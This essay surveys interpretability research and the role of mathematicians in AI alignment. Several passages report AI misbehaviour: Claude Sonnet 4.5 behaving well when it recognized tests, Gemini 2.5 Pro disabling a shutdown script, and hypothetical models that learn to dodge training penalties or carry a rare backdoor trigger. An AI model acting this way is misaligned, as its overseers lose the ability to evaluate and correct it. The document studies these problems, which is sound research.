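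Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, returned to a toy setting, where they knew the true features because they had created the data. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. In trained models, they also restricted some autoencoders so that the directions hardly moved from their random starting points. As Shi and colleagues report, these restricted autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

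### What the negative results leave standing

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the probing experiments tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few concepts, which is not a claim about autoencoders. Marks argued that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better classifiers. "Harmful intent", for example, might depend on a hundred concepts, and then no short list of latents would capture it. Smith and colleagues also list this as a possible explanation for their results, and say they have become less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should have produced better classifiers.

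Marks suggests a fairer test, in which people use their understanding of the latents. In one experiment, a classifier trained to predict people's occupations from short biographies had learned to rely on gender. Marks and colleagues found the latents related to gender and switched them off, without needing any data that separated gender from occupation. Later work showed that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than expected, but argued that there may be no such shortcut for subtler biases.

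The DeepMind team replied that no single experiment had changed their minds. Attempts on several tasks had failed, known flaws such as absorption had accumulated, and most of the successes seemed contrived or involved discovery. They argued that if sparse autoencoders were a major advance, good uses should not be so hard to find. This is a reasonable argument for moving people to other work, but a weaker one against superposition, because a model could store features in superposition even if sparse autoencoders recover them badly.

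Researchers still use the method. In a September 2026 survey of its applications in monitoring, steering, editing and finding circuits, Shi and colleagues found that the recovered features are useful in particular settings. The best remaining reason to use it is for exploration, when a researcher doesn't yet know what to look for. Once they do, a labelled dataset and a probe usually take fewer resources and work at least as well.

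### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had moved from trying to reverse engineer networks completely to working on specific safety problems with whatever methods work.

Its main example came from Anthropic, which ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found a rate of 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it recognized one. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the steering vector, which is a simple tool.

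*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers choose a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models whose solution would be real evidence of progress towards a larger goal. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. After they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over the task, the model always complied.

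The team criticizes its own earlier work on these grounds. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations for a given number of active latents. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew what level of error was good enough, or what an autoencoder with a lower error could be used for. The team learned more from its experiments on harmful prompts.

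The post is milder about ambitious reverse engineering than its title might suggest. It says that near-complete understanding still feels far out of reach, but that the approach might work with more time and some people should continue. It also doesn't rule out toy models, but says researchers who use them or tiny language models should make a stronger case for their relevance, because such systems may have quirks that large ones lack.

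One commenter objected that researchers who must justify everything by its expected use will miss the most important discoveries, and asked readers to imagine Newton having to predict the applications of mechanics before inventing it. Replying to a similar objection in the post's appendix, the team agreed that undirected curiosity sometimes pays off, but argued that researchers already do too much of this work because they enjoy it. Neither side has good data. The work on superposition gives the objection some support, since the researchers who built the toy model couldn't have named a proxy task that led to the Golden Gate Bridge latent. But in the years that followed, better feedback would probably have exposed the method's limits sooner, which supports the team's view.

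### A network with 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mainly on theory, argues instead that ambitious researchers have spent too much time on partly understanding huge models and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones. ARC's *AlgZoo* contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks.

The networks it has studied most find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They read one number at a time and update a short list of neurons *h*:

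new *h* = ReLU(*Ah* + *Bx*)

A final matrix *C* turns *h* into a score for each position. For two numbers, ARC found weights by hand that always give the right answer:

*A* = [[−1, 1], [1, −1]], *B* = (1, −1), *C* = [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]

If the numbers are 3 and 5, the neurons' values are (3, 0) after the first number and (2, 0) after the second. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position. In general, one neuron ends up with the second number minus the first, and the other with the first minus the second, except that negative values are replaced by zero.

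A trained network with the same shape and 10 parameters is wrong on about one in 13,000 random inputs. ARC can derive this error rate from the weights. The difference between the two answers' scores is piecewise linear, and on two of the pieces the coefficients of the two numbers should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048. This slightly tilts the boundary between the two answers, and the area between the tilted boundary and the correct one gives the error rate.

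ARC trained a network with 16 neurons and 432 parameters to find the second-largest number in a sequence of ten, which it does correctly 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out what several of the neurons do. One approximately tracks the largest number so far, not counting the latest, and another tracks how much the latest number raises that maximum. Others track the maximum with one particular number left out, which is useful because leaving out the largest number gives the second largest. But most of the other 11 neurons have too many connections to separate in this way.

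ARC judges an explanation by whether it yields an estimate of the network's accuracy as good as one from testing the network on random inputs, for the same amount of computation. Here 1,000 random inputs give a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. ARC has not matched this kind of performance by reasoning from the weights, and would consider doing so a major breakthrough. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, an August talk on these networks, Hilton (2026) still described them as remarkably hard to interpret fully.

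A language model can easily find the second-largest of ten numbers, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should presumably be able to explain this network first. The argument is weaker for people who only want to detect or change particular behaviours. ARC's standard is unusually strict, and a network with 16 neurons may have to pack its calculations more tightly than a large model does.

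ARC has made more progress with random weights. ARC's *Competing with sampling* discusses results for random networks and for trained ones with two layers. In a later post about ARC's research, one of its members describes a method that, on average over random weights, estimates a simple network's average output more efficiently than sampling does. Trained weights contain structure that random ones don't, and the member admits that ARC does not fully understand a single nontrivial example of how to use that structure. The member adds that good toy examples would be a big advance and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

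In 2025 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network simpler instead of improving the explanation. They trained small language models with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections, and then removed everything a given task didn't need. For the task of closing a quotation in code with the right kind of quotation mark, this left a circuit small enough to follow by hand. Sparser models were easier to understand but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. These models are closer to real ones than AlgZoo's are because they learn from real text, but using one in place of an ordinary model would mean giving up a lot of performance.

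### Telling a useful toy model from an attractive one

One way to test a toy result is to change an assumption known to be false. In the pentagon, all five features are equally common. Elhage and colleagues made one of them rarer, and when it was about 2.5 times as rare as the others, the best arrangement became two opposite pairs, with the rare feature left out. When features often occurred together, the network tended to store them at right angles. Real features vary in frequency and often occur together, so there is little reason to expect pentagons in a language model. The broader finding that rare features can share dimensions doesn't depend on these details, and it led to sparse autoencoders.

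The toy model should also predict something that a rival explanation doesn't. Shi and colleagues point out that neurons that respond to several things are weak evidence for superposition, because a rotation has the same effect. Two features stored along (1, 1) and (1, −1) each activate both neurons, even though the directions are perpendicular and don't overlap. The random transformers were a similar check on the claim that interpretable latents reveal what a model has learned. Researchers could have trained an autoencoder on a transformer with random weights in 2023, which might have kept people from relying on the wrong score.

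Researchers who want to build a practical tool need to compare it with the simplest alternative on a task they chose in advance. The DeepMind team picked a task on which it expected sparse autoencoders to do better, so it learned something when they did worse. Measuring reconstruction error could not have surprised the team in this way, because no value would have counted as failure.

An explanation also needs a test that it could fail. ARC designed a network by hand that solves the ten-number task with 99% accuracy, better than the trained network. This network doesn't adequately explain how the trained one works, because it has 22 neurons instead of 16 and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to it. Trying to derive the trained network's 95.3% accuracy from its weights showed how much was missing from the explanation, as attempts at proof had for the group-operation networks.

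Finally, trying the method early on the next larger case helps. ARC explained the 10-parameter network by checking each flat piece of its output separately. For the 32-parameter network, it had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The number of pieces grows exponentially with sequence length, so this approach was no longer practical by 432 parameters.

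## Do mathematicians over-formalize and discount messy evidence?

Nanda, who studied mathematics at Cambridge, is among the sharpest critics of theory in alignment research. In a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he complained about people who "form beautiful, elegant hypotheses about what happens in real models" that turn out to be wrong. He said some of them write detailed proposals for work on toy models without planning to check a real language model, and that "real models are messy and ugly and cursed". He liked the interviewer's description of interpretability as alien neuroscience for truth-seeking biologists, because researchers have to notice when a model works differently from how they expected.

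ARC's programme drew a similar criticism the same year, that elaborate proofs were unlikely to solve alignment because nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, hacks and intuition.

These complaints contain three independent claims, that mathematicians formalize problems before anyone understands them, that they choose problems for their beauty, and that they trust derivations over measurements. It is also not obvious that mathematicians are the people doing these things. Nanda was describing people drawn to alignment by theoretical arguments, who may have no mathematical training.

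### A theory of agents before there were agents

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, is a historical test case for formalizing a problem early. One commenter in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, recalls that people at MIRI around 2012 to 2014 called alignment more of a mathematics problem than a programming problem.

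MIRI's researchers studied idealized agents that reason by proof. This work produced FairBot, a program that cooperates exactly when it can prove that its partner will. The proof that two FairBots cooperate uses Löb's theorem, which covers any formal system strong enough for arithmetic. If the system can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", it can prove *S* itself. Let *S* be "both FairBots cooperate". If *S* were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates and would therefore cooperate, making *S* true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves *S*, and both programs cooperate.

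Löb's theorem also caused trouble for another of MIRI's problems, tiling agents. Suppose an AI system is designing a successor that acts only after proving that its action is safe. Before approving the design, the original AI tries to prove that any action the successor can prove safe really is safe. If both use the same formal system, Löb's theorem implies that the original AI can prove this about an action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. It would have to check every action itself, so the successor would be of little use.

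Another problem was how a deterministic program should evaluate options it won't take. If the program chooses A, the statement "it chooses B" contradicts a mathematical fact about the program. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, so it would follow both that choosing B earns a million dollars and that it earns nothing. Researchers wanted a better way to reason about such impossible cases, which they call counterlogicals.

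According to the commenter who recalled the slogan, MIRI mostly gave up on solving its technical agenda in time. Yudkowsky has said that too little time remains for this kind of research to have a large effect. Another commenter in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* thinks that many of the problems are either ill-defined or too hard. In this commenter's view, programs are too varied to prove much about them in general, and listing the properties a counterlogical should have requires philosophical progress first. A working mathematician replied that they felt the same way. Someone who had been away from the field for a couple of years called alignment more of a conceptual problem than a mathematical one.

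This history at least partly supports the charge of premature formalization. MIRI's researchers modelled an agent as something that searches for proofs, but today's AI agents are trained networks that choose their actions differently. The theorems are still correct, but they concern the wrong object, which is also what Turner decided about his power-seeking theorem.

But MIRI had no capable agents to experiment on in 2012, so its researchers weren't ignoring evidence that others were collecting. Some of their informal questions also stayed relevant longer than their formal ones. They worried about systems that resist being switched off, and a decade later DeepMind's team was investigating why Gemini 2.5 Pro had disabled a shutdown script. Defenders of foundational research often point out that experimenters now study problems theorists named years earlier. That is a good argument for thinking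 ahead, but it doesn't show that the theorems were needed.

The MIRI case is weaker evidence about mathematical training. MIRI employed trained mathematicians, but Yudkowsky, who did much to shape its programme, is self-taught. Calling a problem ill-defined is also a mathematical judgement, one a good supervisor makes before a student spends three years on the problem.

### Choosing problems because they are pretty

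Nanda acknowledges the appeal of beauty in his interview with The Inside View, where he calls the modular addition algorithm the prettiest anyone has found in a network. He says he is far more productive doing interpretability, because he enjoys it, than he would be working on whatever seemed most important. He thinks people should give more weight to what excites them.

He also credits toy models with one of the field's better discoveries, induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. He and his colleagues at Anthropic found them in a model with two attention layers and no neurons, then looked for them in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Nanda later found them in one with 70 billion. There would be no need to object to elegant toy problems if researchers always checked their findings this way. Experimenters sometimes neglect such checks too, as when teams spent a year or more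 improving sparse autoencoders before anyone compared them properly with simple probes.

Still, people who recruit mathematicians seem to expect beautiful problems to attract them. A commenter in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* recalls a strategy of turning open alignment problems into nice little mathematics problems to draw people in, and asks whether it accomplished anything. Other recruiters present the game theory of programs that can read each other's code as an alternative to the ugly linear algebra of machine learning.

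*ARC's research agenda* (2026) gives a first-hand account of the pull toward formal mathematics, written by a postdoc in integrable systems, a branch of mathematical physics. While moving into AI safety, the postdoc asked whether ARC's programme contained tractable mathematics and whether success would matter. ARC was running a public competition, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to estimate the average output of random networks with eight layers of 256 neurons. The postdoc didn't enter because they saw the task as engineering and "not open mathematics", and they were more interested in extending ARC's method to other functions with enough symmetry.

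That sounds like the fault critics describe, but the postdoc judged the quality of the mathematics separately from its near-term usefulness. The postdoc called the mathematics "genuine, well-posed, and open", but said that anyone who wanted a solution that would matter within a few years should bet on something else. This verdict warrants some caution because ARC had turned the postdoc down for a research programme, although the postdoc reports having reached most of the conclusions earlier. LessWrong also automatically rejected the post under its rule against AI-assisted writing.

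The claim about beauty is plausible, and some of the people concerned more or less admit it. But these individual accounts can't establish how common the habit is among mathematicians, or whether it does more harm than other researchers' habits. An engineer may choose a problem because it has a benchmark to improve on, which is no better a reason than beauty.

### Do mathematicians trust derivations over measurements?

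Mathematicians accept evidence short of proof. Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and the twin prime conjecture says there are infinitely many such pairs. A number near *N* is prime with a frequency of about 1/log *N*. If *x* and *x* + 2 were prime independently of each other, there would be about 6,250 pairs below one million. They aren't independent (for example, *x* + 2 is odd whenever *x* is), and correcting for all such effects raises the estimate to about 8,250. The actual count is 8,169. This argument proves nothing about larger numbers, but mathematicians generally find it convincing, as David Matolcsi (2025) notes in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*.

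Sometimes it's also right to doubt a measurement because it conflicts with a theory. Nanda's interview gives an example involving Othello, a board game played with black and white pieces. Other researchers had trained a network to predict legal-looking sequences of moves, and wanted to know whether it represented the state of the board. Linear probes for the colour of each square worked badly, but nonlinear ones worked well. This was odd if networks usually represent things as directions, so Nanda looked for a direction that the researchers had missed.

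He found that the network recorded whether a piece belonged to the player about to move, not whether it was black. Let *m* be 1 if the piece belongs to that player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The piece is black exactly when *m* × *t* = 1. A nonlinear probe can compute this product, but a linear probe can only add multiples of *m* and *t*, so it can't read the colour even when the network stores both as directions.

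The original measurements were correct, but they tested the wrong description of the board. Nanda's theoretical expectation led him to run a better experiment, which settled the question. If he had relied on the expectation without testing it, his own criticism would have applied to him.

ARC's programme is a harder case. It aims to explain trained networks automatically and to use the explanations to predict how the networks will behave on untested inputs. Its researchers start from the belief that every surprising mathematical fact has a reasonably short explanation, if we allow informal arguments like the one about twin primes. A neural network is a mathematical object, so its behaviour should have an explanation too.

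Matolcsi worked on this at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical. His main objection concerns model behaviour that depends on facts about the world. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of who became president of the United States, and nothing inside the network explains that. ARC therefore has to accept some facts as given. But if researchers may accept "Obama follows Barack", they need a reason not to accept "this model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to", which could conceal deception.

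Explaining too much would also be a mistake. A model may encode that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A search for the best explanation could then run out of computing power rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never used, before reaching anything related to safety.

According to Matolcsi, his colleagues often put off their hardest questions until they had solved this problem, which they avoided because they had made so little progress on it. This firsthand account from a theorist is the best evidence here for the third claim. An ARC researcher replied that Matolcsi was basically right and that no realistic application could avoid the problem, but that it should become more concrete once ARC had a working notion of explanation.

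Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gave a more specific answer in the comments. ARC now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone, and to accept as given only facts about the data, preferring simple ones. For example, "Obama follows Barack" is simple and takes up very few of the model's parameters, whereas "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a preference for simple facts would exclude it. Christiano would still postpone most of this work until ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings.

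Mathematicians often solve the clean part of a problem first. That is reasonable when the rest can wait, but success on the clean part may give little information about the rest. According to *ARC's research agenda*, ARC's main concrete result so far is an estimation method for networks with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve. The method tracks the mean, the variance and a few higher corrections from layer to layer instead of running the network many times. Networks in actual use have trained weights and inputs that don't follow a bell curve.

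The postdoc, a mathematician, also uses messy evidence to challenge a neat assumption. Michael Winer, an ARC researcher, had argued that it's safe to learn about a model's inputs by sampling them, because the process that produces them, unlike the model, hasn't been optimized in a way that might make it deceptive. The postdoc objects that some inputs do come from models, because users paste one model's output into another, search tools retrieve pages that models wrote, and agents increasingly take instructions from other agents.

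The third claim seems fair as a warning about ARC but unconvincing as a claim about mathematicians in general. Christiano's forecasts in *Returning to ARC* (2026) also make the programme easier to judge. He gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes the researchers' work obsolete, and thinks that if it fails, there's a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

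### What tests of today's models can't settle

People can also rely too heavily on the measurements they already have. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* (2026), Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI says that mathematicians sometimes discuss AI's current abilities without trying to predict how those abilities will develop. He adds that many people find this tempting.

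Defenders of theory make a similar point about safety in their main reply to critics. Developers want to know how a more capable model will behave, but they can only test the models they have. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the general problem that a model can do well on its training loss and still act unsafely when the inputs change, when someone writes a hostile prompt, or when the reward was wrong.

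Christiano describes a case in which more testing of the same kind might not help. Suppose developers find bad behaviour in a model and penalize it in training until it disappears. Training may have removed the model's tendency to misbehave, or it may have made the model better at avoiding the penalty, and the model would pass the test either way. In the second case, a sufficiently capable model might eventually prevent people from noticing or correcting what it does. Christiano estimates a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

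Testing can also miss bad behavior that has a rare trigger. *ARC's research agenda* gives the example of a model that behaves well until it sees the correct factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. The model could verify the factors with one multiplication, but testers can't include them in a test, so no number of ordinary test runs would reveal the problem. This example is also difficult for ARC's own approach. If the method estimates the probability of a catastrophe, and the trigger is rare enough, the correct estimate will be too small to cause concern.

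Defenders of theory argue that experiments alone don't justify extrapolation, because we always need some model of which differences between the tested cases and the new ones matter. People's intuitions are good enough for everyday tasks like making a sandwich, but nobody has practice with superhuman AI, so it helps to write the assumptions down for others to check. Defenders can also answer the argument that deep learning progressed mostly by trial and error. That method was practical because a failed training run usually wasted only money and time. If some errors with powerful AI would be very harmful, researchers need to learn more from fewer attempts.

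This is a good argument for having theory, but it doesn't make any particular theory reliable. A theorem applies to stronger models only if they meet its assumptions, and someone has to check whether they do.

The argument is also stronger against behavioural tests than against experiments in general. In an experiment on a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers used a steering vector to make it less aware of being tested and found misbehaviour that ordinary testing had missed. The method might not work on a model that represented its situation in a more complicated way, but neither side can know this in advance.

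The two camps may disagree less than their slogans suggest. Despite its interest in theory, ARC has published an empirical paper on estimating the probabilities of rare language model outputs. Christiano now thinks he underrated scientific understanding in 2016. He thinks it should make up the large majority of alignment work, with a smaller effort on fundamentally new methods in case the existing ones fail.

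### Who is impressed by a meaningless equation?

Bad mathematics can also enter a field because readers admire mathematics. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, writes that he moved from pure mathematics to social science in mid-career and found people using mathematics to make points that needed only simple logic, to make papers look impressive, or to treat properties of a model as properties of the world. His complaint closely resembles the one about mathematicians in alignment research, but he is a mathematician criticizing people in social science.

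He tested his impression on 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees, recruited through an online labour market. Most had a master's degree and 12% had a doctorate. Each participant read the abstracts of two real papers, one about food sharing among foragers and one about the job prospects of former prisoners, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson had added a sentence to one of the abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence announced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and contained an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. It made no sense in either abstract.

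He then subtracted each person's rating of the unaltered abstract from their rating of the altered one. Half of the participants saw the equation in the first abstract and half in the second, so a general preference for one of the papers should roughly cancel out. The ranges in the last column are 95% confidence intervals calculated from his averages and standard deviations.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage from the equation | Range |
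|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

The equation raised ratings among people from the humanities and social sciences but not, on average, among those from mathematics, science and technology. The gap between the groups was 7.9 points, or about 2.4 standard errors. Experience with research papers didn't seem to reduce the effect, which was at least as strong among participants who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

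Eriksson's result suggests a weakness in readers without technical training and gives no evidence of one in mathematicians. But it can't show that studying mathematics protects people, because he didn't assign participants to their degrees and, as he points out, the groups may differ in other ways. The first group also combines mathematicians with biologists and engineers, so we can't tell how the mathematicians did. And it is much easier to recognize that an equation is irrelevant to food sharing than to recognize that a sensible-looking theorem is irrelevant to a trained network.

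Technical reviewers can be misled too. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), researchers lengthened some peer reviews without adding anything useful, then asked other reviewers to rate the quality of the reviews. The padded versions scored 4.29 on average and the originals 3.73. The experiment tested length, not equations, but it gives some reason to doubt that experts are unaffected by superficial features.

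Decorative mathematics does get past expert readers in some fields. *The complex dynamics of wishful thinking* (2013) examines three psychology articles that applied differential equations to human emotions and teamwork, and finds that none of them justified using the equations. The habit is familiar enough in machine learning to have inspired a spoof, *From Zero to Hero* (2023), which advises researchers to use as many Greek letters as possible, though a spoof isn't evidence of how common the habit is. The Adam optimizer is popular even though its original proof contained an error, which shows how little a theorem can matter to a paper's success.

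A writer needs some mathematical skill to produce equations that look convincing but add nothing, so training may help people mislead readers as well as notice when a paper is misleading. Readers and reviewers create the incentive when they reward equations they haven't checked. In a field where many readers are strong programmers with modest mathematics, a person who can ask what each symbol measures in the experiment is useful mainly as a critic, including of other mathematicians.

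## Do mathematically trained researchers do better, and who recruits them?

Most claims about mathematicians in alignment research rest on arguments about how they think. Less evidence exists about how well they perform, and it consists mainly of employers' opinions, a few facts about who joins training programmes, and anecdotes. Several organizations are still recruiting mathematicians because they believe mathematical training will help.

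### What safety teams said they wanted

For MATS, a mentorship programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior researchers, organization leaders, funders and others in AI safety in the winter and spring of 2024 (*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, 2024). The interviews were anonymous and lasted between half an hour and two hours.

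The report sorts researchers into three types. Iterators run many experiments quickly and adjust their plans to the results. Connectors link experiments to theory and choose what to test based on a broader view of the problem. Amplifiers mainly manage people and projects.

Safety teams at the largest AI companies had a long backlog of experiments, and most wanted experienced Iterators. They particularly valued people who could run a series of experiments without formalizing the intermediate results. Small organizations also wanted Iterators, because most of them existed to pursue one founder's ideas and had little use for another Connector. Organizations with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers most. Universities valued Connectors more than other employers did, but still mostly wanted Iterators. According to a footnote, there were few openings for theorists whose work had little to do with current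 AI systems.

Mathematicians are not all Connectors, so this is not bad news for them as a group. The report lists Nanda, who studied mathematics at Cambridge, as an Iterator, and says most Connectors can design and run experiments. The three types describe how people work rather than what they studied. However, the interviews suggest that someone who insists on formalizing every step would have had trouble getting hired.

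The report describes a consensus without counting answers, so we can't tell how many interviewees held each view. One reader objected that asking existing organizations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team said managers were the team's most important hires. They added that the team's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, which produced the Golden Gate Bridge latent, would have been impossible without research engineers.

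MATS repeated the exercise in late 2025 with 23 interviews. Technical teams still preferred Iterators, but most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI did more of the routine experimental work. Employers gave more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a trusted colleague's recommendation, than to credentials, interviews or publications, so a mathematics degree alone would not have impressed them much.

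The 2025 report calls research taste perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. One mathematician who encourages others to join the field has claimed that nobody has better taste than mathematicians. The interviews don't support or refute this, because the employers meant taste in choosing and scoping AI safety projects, not in mathematics.

### Who joins, and what programmes ask for

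Data on participants' backgrounds are sparse. Among MATS alumni who answered one survey, 40% had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 40% a master's and 20% a doctorate. These figures don't show how many had studied mathematics, or whether those who had did better than the rest.

Entry requirements at least show which skills mentors think applicants need. One description in the theory track at MATS calls an applicant's fit "roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill". It adds that someone with great philosophical depth and almost no mathematics might be acceptable, but would probably struggle to produce or evaluate proofs.

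Another MATS project concerns singular learning theory, which draws on algebraic geometry. Applicants for its empirical side need machine-learning engineering experience and research experience, which can be from another field, but only a shallow familiarity with the theory. So even in this unusually mathematical area, mentors expect experimenters to start with engineering experience and learn the mathematics later.

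### Wentworth's case for physicists

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the field has been recruiting the wrong people. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He assumes they work on easy problems instead of important ones, and tries to explain why.

Wentworth's main explanation is a selection effect. Suppose Alice spends a few months on a hard problem, correctly realizes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for another field. Bob chooses an easier problem and gets results, so he stays and funders keep supporting him. The field gradually fills with people like Bob, whether or not their problems matter. Wentworth also thinks that many newcomers see no way to start on a hard problem and switch to an easier one without admitting it.

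Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, and to give them a community mostly separate from the existing field. He says physicists often see "footholds" on the hard problems where others see none, and cites the people at ILIAD, a theory conference, as an example. When a commenter interpreted this as a point about intelligence, Wentworth replied that he cared more about physicists' large stock of applied-mathematics tools. Someone who knows many methods is more likely to notice that a new problem resembles an old one.

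This is an argument for mathematical knowledge more than for proof discipline, and it isn't an argument for mathematicians in general. Wentworth writes that a doctorate in almost any other technical field doesn't give comparable skill. He also says the degree itself is unnecessary, and he has only an undergraduate degree.

Several people disputed his account. He had blamed university clubs for filling the field with ordinary science undergraduates, but someone from MATS replied that undergraduates made up only about 20% of participants in its last four or so programmes. Personal recommendations, posts on X and online courses had each brought in more applicants than student groups. Another critic pointed out that theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones, so a determined researcher may spend years on the wrong one.

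A commenter who had recruited in France said they had already tried seeking out medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad and students from the École normale supérieure, one of the country's most selective universities. According to the commenter, the people who succeeded in the long run were instead those who were motivated, already knew the arguments about AI risk, and shared their work online. The commenter also cited Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who worked on safety at OpenAI and, in their view, mostly applied techniques he already knew, but they acknowledged that he was a single case.

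Wentworth's own selection model weakens his evidence. Physicists who found no footholds had little reason to attend a conference on the hard problems, so most of the people he met there had found some or believed they had. To learn whether physicists make progress more often than other people, he would also have to count those who tried and left.

### A Fields medallist moves to OpenAI

Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal in July 2026 for his part in proving the André–Oort conjecture. At a press conference afterwards, he announced that he would work on AI safety at OpenAI, an appointment that machine-learning professor Luca Ambrogioni compared to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager". According to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (2026), Tsimerman considers AI safety the most important question of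 our time and thinks a machine-learning lab is the best place for him to work on it.

*The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026) reports that Tsimerman wants to use the formal language and verification methods of mathematics to evaluate AI's progress and understand its decisions. In *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (TIME, 2026), Tsimerman calls mathematics critical to understanding a technology's theoretical foundation "in a precise, reproducible, and rigorous way". That sounds like the preference for formal methods that critics worry about. But he doesn't fit the complaint that mathematicians choose problems for their beauty. *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) says he most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so.

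In September, Tsimerman announced that he had co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and would be its scientific director. The institute aims to develop methods to quantify the risks of AI. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reports that the institute will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with people who build advanced models. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has provided an initial US$10 million.

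Tsimerman argues that mathematicians should be involved because nobody yet has the right ideas for making superintelligent AI safe, and mathematicians are used to working on problems without known answers. In Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* (2026), he asks how anyone can look at the "pile of numbers" in a neural network and work out what it has learned. Interpretability researchers have mostly approached this question through experiments. The institute plans to hold seminars, working groups and guest lectures, much like a mathematics department, but it will publish lecture notes and blog posts when peer review would be too slow. Its first full research semester begins in January 2027, so it has no record to judge yet.

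### Invitations, courses and residencies

Levine organizes his invitation by field of mathematics, so that logicians, probabilists and algebraists can each start from what they know. He expects them mainly to help define what an AI system should do and measure whether it does it. He also suggests that they design models that are easier to understand.

The problems he offers are mostly theoretical. One is to find how long a proof FairBot must be able to search for before two copies of it cooperate. Another is to find how many experiments it takes to recover an agent's causal model if each experiment reveals only one randomly sampled action. Both come with a small computation to try first, but neither requires training a language model.

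Levine says in his announcement of the accompanying problem collection that Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems while he was writing the survey. A mathematician who picks one should therefore check whether it is open and whether a solution would matter to anyone working on AI systems.

Mathematical institutes have begun to offer training too. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, 'Mathematical Science of AI Safety'*, held in November and December 2025, was for mathematicians who want to contribute but "lack a clear entry point". Most of the talks were theoretical, including seven by Vanessa Kosoy on learning theory and the theory of agents. Chris Olah of Anthropic spoke about interpretability, and Chris Elliott presented experiments that test singular learning theory in reinforcement learning.

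The Fields Institute in Toronto offers a *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course* on mathematics for AI safety, which runs from September to December 2026 and has room for 60 students. Its *Centre for Mathematical AI* also advertises two-year postdoctoral positions in the subject. Iliad, which organized the conference that Wentworth praised, teaches a course called the Iliad Intensive. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub has invited Oxford mathematics students to its fellowship, and one of the projects it thought would interest them uses category theory and linear logic.

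PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* came closer to combining the two kinds of work. Participants spent six weeks in London exploring mathematical approaches to alignment with mentors experienced in connecting deep mathematics with empirical machine learning. The organizers hoped participants would then raise money to start research groups or join existing projects.

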